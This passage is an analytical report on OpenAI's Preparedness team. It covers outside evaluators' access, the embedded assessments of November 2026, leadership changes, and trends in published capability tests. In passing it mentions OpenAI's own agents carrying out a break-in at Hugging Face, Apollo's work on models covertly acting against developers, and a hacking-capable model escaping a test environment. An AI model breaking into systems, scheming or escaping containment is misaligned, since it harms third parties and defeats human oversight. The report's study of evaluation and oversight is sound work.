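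Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from tests that could have stopped a model's release, though they can freely publish results from tests they run after the release. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system cards.

While reviewing the gpt-oss study, METR compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to describe how OpenAI had handled the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential, and METR complied. METR said the review process had not changed its conclusions. The edit was small, but it removed evidence on the point where METR was still dissatisfied.

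By 2026, METR was also trying assessments that did not depend on a release date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies still decided which of that information METR could make public.

The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders a closer look at OpenAI, but they had little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they acknowledged that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt,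 said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

### The embedded assessments of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access". The company signed its first agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the task, access could include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers. OpenAI said the programme also supported its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed that September.

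Each organisation agreed to a different task, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run, with access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
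| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules for disagreements. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a deletion affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

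These rules are a real improvement on simple approval before publication, because readers will know when something is missing and can allow for it. They will still have to take Apollo's word for a conclusion if OpenAI removes the evidence. OpenAI can also refuse access in the first place on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, Mother Jones reported. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

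Much of the criticism concerned conversations with staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

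Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the break-in. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already publicly promised access. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and suggests that the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

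OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims.

The terms still give evaluators less access than an employee has. In October, METR had recommended that independent evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi also objects that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For capability ratings, that would include comparing the scores with the unpublished thresholds,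 which METR could not do in 2025.

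## What changed in the published output as leaders changed

Three people led Preparedness between October 2023 and July 2026, and for about ten months nobody held the title. During that period OpenAI published an experiment with 100 participants, then released open programming benchmarks, and later reported its results mainly in system cards. These changes overlapped with the changes in leadership, but a study takes months to prepare, so the person leading the team when a study appears may not have started it.

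### Three heads and a ten-month gap

Aleksander Madry was the first head of the Preparedness team. Obsolete dates the team's founding to December 2023, the month OpenAI published the beta framework, but *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023) had reported on it by 26 October. In July 2024, OpenAI told staff that Madry would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than his old one.

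Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that month, and Tejal Patwardhan, an author of the January 2024 biology study, began managing the team's daily work. In mid-April 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, so he must have left in late March. Some later coverage leaves him out. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, calls Madry the previous head, which could make readers think the job had been empty since 2024.

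OpenAI did not replace Candela at first. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose chair would change every year. Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months and was deciding which protections the test results called for. Several teams shared the rest of the work, some focusing on capabilities, others on evaluations and others on safeguards. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also responsible for preparedness evaluations, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

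On 27 December 2025, Altman advertised for a new head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's job listing, *Head of Preparedness*, described one "directly responsible leader" who would build and coordinate evaluations, threat models and safeguards. The new head would lead a small team, interpret its results for launch decisions, and develop tests that were "scalable across rapid product cycles".

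Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had worked there since May 2025 and before that at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him as writing that there was a lot of work to do "and not much time to do it".

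### The reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the changes to staff in a memo obtained by WIRED. Agarwal also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

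The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining. Scandinaro stayed at the company but moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

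An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling TNW and ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, also describes Preparedness as an existing team that measures capabilities, develops safeguards and coordinates the work.

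Neither side disputes that OpenAI divides the work by subject, as TNW pointed out when it added the denial to its article on 18 August. TNW also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing the article. The two sides may disagree mostly about whether people under separate subject leads still form a team. OpenAI named neither those leads nor a current head of Preparedness in its statement, so the statement does not settle whether anyone has the job the company advertised in December.

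CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* places the decision to disband the team days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. TNW counts from the break-in itself and puts the gap at weeks. OpenAI had already begun merging safety with research before it discovered that its agents were responsible for the break-in, though the order of events suggests a connection to some readers.

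### What OpenAI published under each arrangement

The table lists stand-alone works that report a new test or experiment on a dangerous capability, or on the programming and research skills that OpenAI uses to assess self-improvement. OpenAI must also have credited Preparedness with the work or used it in testing under the framework. The table excludes policies, announcements and audits of existing benchmarks, and it groups system cards that contain new Preparedness results. The first column gives the leadership arrangement at the time of publication, and the fourth gives the main method.

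| Leadership | Publication | Date and form | Method | What OpenAI released | Authors shared with the 2024 study include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | GPT-4 and biological threats | January 2024, study | Human | Results data, but not the full tasks | The original study |
| Candela | SWE-bench Verified | August 2024, benchmark | Automated, with human screening | Tasks and ratings | Chowdhury, Liu, Madry |
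| Candela | MLE-bench | October 2024, benchmark | Automated | Code for preparing data and grading | Chowdhury, Liu, Madry, Patwardhan |
| Candela | SWE-Lancer | February 2025, benchmark | Automated | A public set of tasks | Patwardhan |
| Candela | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5 | August 2024 to February 2025, system cards | Both | Scores, with many tasks private | Not compared |
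| No head | PaperBench | April 2025, benchmark | Automated, with a human baseline | Rubrics and code | Patwardhan |
| No head | Fine-tuning of gpt-oss | August 2025, study | Automated | Paper, but not the dangerous model | None |
| No head | o3 and o4-mini, ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | April to November 2025, system cards | Both | Scores, with many tasks private | Not compared |
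| Scandinaro | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026, system card | Automated | Scores | Not compared |
| Subject leads | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber | September and November 2026, system cards | Both | Scores and selected findings | Not compared |

Grouped by publication date, the stand-alone works are one human study under Madry, three open benchmarks under Candela, and one benchmark and one fine-tuning study in the gap. The table lists none under Scandinaro or the subject leads.

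The system cards listed are only examples, so these counts are minimums: six under Candela, five in the gap, one under Scandinaro and two under the subject leads. A complete count would be higher, especially for 2026, and would depend on how one treated updates. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's deployment safety page listed eight recent cards, updates and addenda, including one for an image classifier and one for a voice model. The smaller numbers for 2026 therefore don't show that OpenAI published fewer cards.

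Whether the two empty periods contain any stand-alone work also depends on the rule. A looser rule would add the February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified to Scandinaro's period, and OpenAI's figures on its own use of research agents to the period under the subject leads. Neither was a new benchmark or an experiment with participants. Other work may be missing because OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page has headings for research, safety and security but none for Preparedness. The empty periods therefore don't show that the company stopped releasing benchmarks.

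### Did human studies give way to benchmarks, then to private tests?

The stand-alone works roughly follow the expected order, with a large human study first and then four open benchmarks in about eight months. After August 2025, the Preparedness results in the table appear only in system cards. But the stages overlap almost completely when the cards are included. OpenAI was already reporting private tests in the GPT-4o card the month it released SWE-bench Verified, and it released two more open benchmarks while publishing five more cards.

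OpenAI also continued to run human studies after January 2024, including trials for GPT-4o and ChatGPT agent. Its survey on GPT-4o's voice had far more participants than the stand-alone study. But the company described these later studies much more briefly.

The four open benchmarks all test programming or machine learning, so they were also no replacement for the human studies, which covered different abilities. In biology, OpenAI moved from trials to private question sets and expert opinion, and never released an open benchmark of its own.

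Cybersecurity hardly fits the expected sequence, because OpenAI relied on automated exercises from the start. The Astra card also gave more information about what the model could do than the short list of hacking scores for GPT-4o, which shows that a system card can contain a substantial study.

What declined most clearly was stand-alone work with data, tasks or code that outsiders could examine for themselves.

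### When the work began

OpenAI probably began at least two of its benchmarks under Madry, although it published them under Candela. SWE-bench Verified came out weeks after Madry's reassignment. It needed about 5,100 ratings from Python developers, and OpenAI is unlikely to have recruited them, collected the ratings and built the benchmark in that time. MLE-bench followed in October and still listed Madry as an author.

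PaperBench raises the same problem at the end of Candela's tenure. It appeared in early April 2025, after he had left but before his departure was public. Most of the work on its rubrics and its trials with people and models must have happened while he was head.

OpenAI has not published the projects' start dates, so the counts in the second column below are estimates based on each project's authors and the work it required.

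| Leadership | Published in the period | Probably begun in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | 1 human study | 1 human study, 2 benchmarks |
| Candela | 3 benchmarks | 2 benchmarks |
| No head | 1 benchmark, 1 fine-tuning study | 1 fine-tuning study |
| Scandinaro | None | None identified |
| Subject leads | None | None identified |

On this estimate, Madry's team started as many benchmarks as Candela's. The move towards automated tests began before the first change of leader, so that change cannot have caused it. OpenAI probably also ran most of the experiments with human participants reported in the GPT-4o system card under Madry, since it had completed its initial ratings for the model by May 2024.

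The overlap in authorship is another reason to doubt a clean break. Patwardhan worked on the human biology study under Madry and then on MLE-bench, SWE-Lancer and PaperBench. Heidecke was an author of the last two, and Glaese, who took charge of safety in July 2026, was an author of PaperBench. People with experience of open publication were therefore still in senior positions when the stand-alone benchmarks in the table stopped. Their presence rules out a complete change of staff as the cause, but it doesn't show how freely the team chose its projects, because the same researcher may do very different work if a new manager changes the budget or the deadlines.

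Scandinaro was head too briefly for the published output to show much about his influence. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, with OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity, came out two days after Altman announced his appointment, so his arrival can't explain it. The reported reorganisation followed less than six months later. Hong and colleagues ran their eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026. Even if Scandinaro had ordered a similar trial on his first day, it might not have been ready before his role changed.

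The same applies to the subject leads. Their teams could report Astra's results quickly because OpenAI already had test environments, outside partners and a framework. Any project they started from scratch in August 2026 might not be published until well into 2027.

### Which explanations fit the record

The clearest difference in the table is that OpenAI released benchmarks for programming but not for biology. Biology tasks are dangerous to publish, so OpenAI kept most of them private under every leader. But that danger changed little over the period, so it cannot explain why OpenAI ran a large human study in the Preparedness team's first months and apparently did not repeat it.

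Money alone doesn't explain that well either. Fifty experts working the median three hours at $100 an hour would have earned about $15,000 together, slightly less than the cost of two full runs of PaperBench with o1 before grading. Recruitment, security and task-writing would have added much more. But OpenAI offered one safety manager $555,000 a year, so staff time was probably scarcer than money, and every new model required more of it.

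Faster releases increase that demand and are consistent with the shift towards system cards. From August 2024 to the end of February 2025, OpenAI averaged about one of the listed cards every six weeks. In his July 2026 memo, Chen wrote that the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". Job advertisements are also consistent with the shift. *Researcher, Preparedness*, for a post on the OpenAI team, lists capability reports and material for system cards among what the researcher will produce for "high-stakes launches".

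Faster publication does not fully explain the change in output, because Candela's period included three benchmarks as well as a rapid series of system cards. A faster schedule limits human trials much more than benchmarks, because the team can rerun a benchmark on each new model.

Saturated tests help explain why OpenAI kept replacing its question sets and hacking exercises. OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified only 18 months after its release, which may have made another public benchmark seem not worth the effort. But saturation should have made human studies more attractive in biology.

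The 2025 framework had an immediate effect on persuasion and autonomous replication. Both lost their binding status in April 2025, and the next system card had no results for either. But the wider move away from human trials had begun by December 2024, when OpenAI based o1's biology results mainly on question sets and expert judgements. OpenAI also promised in the framework to share new benchmarks, so the policy did not require it to stop publishing them. The effects of the framework can't be fully separated from those of Candela's leadership, because Candela was closely involved in writing it.

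Staff departures probably mattered less in 2024 than the headlines suggested. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. His estimate covered the whole company, and Preparedness itself released MLE-bench and SWE-Lancer in the following months. The August 2025 fine-tuning study shared no authors with the 2024 biology study, so new staff could evidently still do ambitious stand-alone work, even when the team had no head.

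A leader can still affect whether slow work gets done. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If that is right, his successors may have found it harder to get staff and time for large experiments. After he left, OpenAI does not appear to have begun another human biology study as large as the first. That is consistent with his successors having less influence, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI having more models to test each year, in which case it would have made the same choice under Madry.

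The events of spring 2025 are especially hard to separate. Within a few weeks, Candela left, OpenAI distributed his duties, the new framework came out, and the Financial Times reported much shorter testing times. PaperBench, the last open benchmark in the table, also appeared during those weeks. With so few publications, counting them can't show which of these changes mattered most. Internal start dates and a list of the studies that OpenAI considered and rejected would be far more useful than a longer list of publications.

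On the public evidence, a test's subject best explains whether OpenAI released it, and the pace of model releases best explains why results moved into system cards. Leadership changes may have contributed, particularly to the loss of large human studies, but the evidence that they did is weaker.

### Dividing responsibility by subject

OpenAI has now divided Preparedness work twice. In April 2025 it divided the work by function, so the people measuring capabilities and the people designing safeguards could be on different teams. It then advertised for and hired a single leader to oversee all of it. The 2026 arrangement divides the work by type of danger, so a lead for biology or cybersecurity can in principle follow one danger from the first test to the final safeguard.

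The argument for subject leads is that they work closer to the engineers. A separate risk team may write a warning that nobody building the model acts on, or learn about an important change only shortly before launch. A cybersecurity lead who works with the engineers could notice that a new tool has made a model better at hacking and change the tests immediately. Chen made a similar case for the wider merger, writing that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. TNW adds that many security organisations have divided their work this way and considered it an improvement.

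On the other reading, nobody is responsible for the whole judgement, including for noticing when two subject teams use different standards of proof. For example, OpenAI used a precautionary standard in biology and cybersecurity but did not publicly apply it to its research intern. A risk can also involve more than one subject. A model's skill at breaking into software could help it escape a test environment that the self-improvement team relies on, and perhaps neither team's lead would consider that combined risk their responsibility.

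TNW's July article also cites critics who say a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. The subject leads report to Jain and, if the July arrangement still holds, through her to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Close contact with the engineers gives the leads better information but may make it harder for them to stop a project their own managers want to finish.

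SAG is the obvious candidate to be responsible for the overall judgement, but OpenAI's denial did not mention it, and Agarwal, who was leading it in 2025, had left the company. OpenAI did name Jain, the leads' common superior, but her job covers much more than catastrophic risk. OpenAI had also announced that it was revising the framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the announcement to 18 August, the day TNW and ETV Bharat added the company's denial to their articles. A new version could state who resolves disagreements between the leads.

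TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced the next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September and GPT-6 Cyber's in November, so dividing the work did not stop it from reporting severe findings. But both ratings were in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had strong tests and customers who wanted the capability. A harder case for the new structure would be a danger that involved several subjects and had no product OpenAI could sell.
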